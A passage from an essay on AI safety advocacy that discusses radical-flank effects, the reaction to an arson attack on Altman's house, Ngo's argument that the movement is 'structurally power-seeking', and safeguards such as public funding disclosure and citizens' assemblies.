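The design is strong because the moderate group stayed the same throughout, so only the contrast with the militants could explain the difference. But participants read clear descriptions of two groups. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as separate, but doubts that the public would see them that way in AI safety, where the groups may share donors and few outsiders can tell them apart. Participants also answered soon after reading about the groups, so their answers are a poor guide to how they would feel after months of attacks.

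After the petrol bomb attack on Altman's house, critics quickly connected the violence with peaceful groups. PauseAI condemned the attack immediately. In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, argued that people who keep insisting extinction is imminent should not be surprised when a follower turns to extreme action, even if they never call for it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Fortune that it was easy to confuse violent groups with those that campaign for regulation or a pause. Both may be right, because an honest warning can alarm an unstable person without being false or making its author an accomplice.

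Fournes worries about much milder tactics than arson. He told the newspaper that direct action would provoke an "immune response" from society and let the AI laboratories call protesters criminals. The 2022 experiments suggest he could be too pessimistic about his own group, as long as people know that PauseAI members were not the ones shouting in the hotel. Casual newspaper readers might well not distinguish between the two groups after a year in which they had marched together.

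### Why gaining influence invites distrust

Richard Ngo offers a more general reason why a successful coalition may lose people's trust. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), written while he worked at OpenAI, he calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to do things that increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students and prefer to hire people who share their concerns. All campaigners do some of this, but Ngo thinks AI safety advocates do more because they feel more urgency and have concentrated on elites.

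Outsiders can see who is gaining money and influence, but not their motives. People who want power for its own sake also offer noble reasons, so it is sensible to judge a proposal partly by who it would make more powerful. An advocate with good intentions therefore meets the same resistance as one without them, and better arguments may not help.

PauseAI's own plan shows how this could happen. As Miller describes it in *One year of PauseAI UK*, an international agency would decide when developers could build more powerful systems. Once researchers had learned how to make AI do what people want, the agency would control any superhuman AI before its release and could use it to enforce the agreement. A large enough group of countries could veto the release. Miller means this to protect countries that might otherwise lose out, but someone who already distrusts international bodies will mainly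 notice that one of them would hold the world's most powerful technology.

The Future of Life Institute faces a similar problem. It organised the pause letter, the superintelligence statement, the New Orleans meeting and the Washington Assembly, and paid for the advertisements, so a sceptic may ask whether this is a coalition or just one institute and its supporters. The teachers' union and the churches have their own members and purposes, which is a good answer as long as they sometimes act without the institute.

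A later reviewer of Ngo's post thinks the advice matters less than it first seemed. He argues that American politics divides along party lines over any subject that becomes important enough, however cooperatively advocates behave, and that only electoral reform would change this. The votes on data centres are a counterexample, at least for now, because they drew strong feelings and support from both parties.

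### Safeguards and whether anyone has tried them

When a word is vague, Critch asks people to stop using it and say what they mean. For a campaign, this means naming the measure it wants adopted. The 2025 superintelligence statement did so and lost the chief executives' signatures. That loss was worth accepting, because the executives had never agreed with the campaigners.

Miller relies on the name PauseAI to stop anyone from watering down the group's main demand. This seems to work, since the group still asks for a pause after three years. Leicht could object that a group named after its demand cannot change course when the technology changes. PauseAI UK has added smaller demands, including a law on liability for AI harms and a way to report AI-assisted cyberattacks to the government's AI Security Institute, but dropping the pause would be harder.

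Moderates can also publicly distance themselves from militants. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, when clips appeared in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted his words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down. The center lost a gifted communicator, but dismissing him would have made it harder for anyone to blame the center for arson later.

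Donors have mostly ignored Leicht's advice to keep away from movement-building. If they fund campaigns, they should at least do so publicly, as the Future of Life Institute did. Disclosure prevents an embarrassing discovery of hidden funding, though it does not help a senator tell real concern from paid persuasion.

Ngo recommends work that outsiders will see as legitimate, such as informing the public or preventing anyone from gaining too much control over AI. Pull the Plug has come closest to this with its citizens' assemblies. Its *About Us* page warns that the group will set up an assembly itself if the government will not fund one, and its December programme included a discussion of the results of what it called Britain's first major Citizens' Assembly on AI. Campaigners who leave a decision to an assembly are hard to accuse of wanting that power for themselves. But they have to accept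 the result, and an advocate who expects extinction may be unwilling to risk a decision they disagree with.

Ngo also suggests caring less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, because competent officials will take the danger seriously as the evidence grows. Few advocates seem to have tried this. The groups that wrote to Schumer and Jeffries in November 2026 wanted committee chairs who already supported binding rules. That was reasonable for people hoping for a law in the new Congress, but Ngo expects others to resist this sort of pressure.
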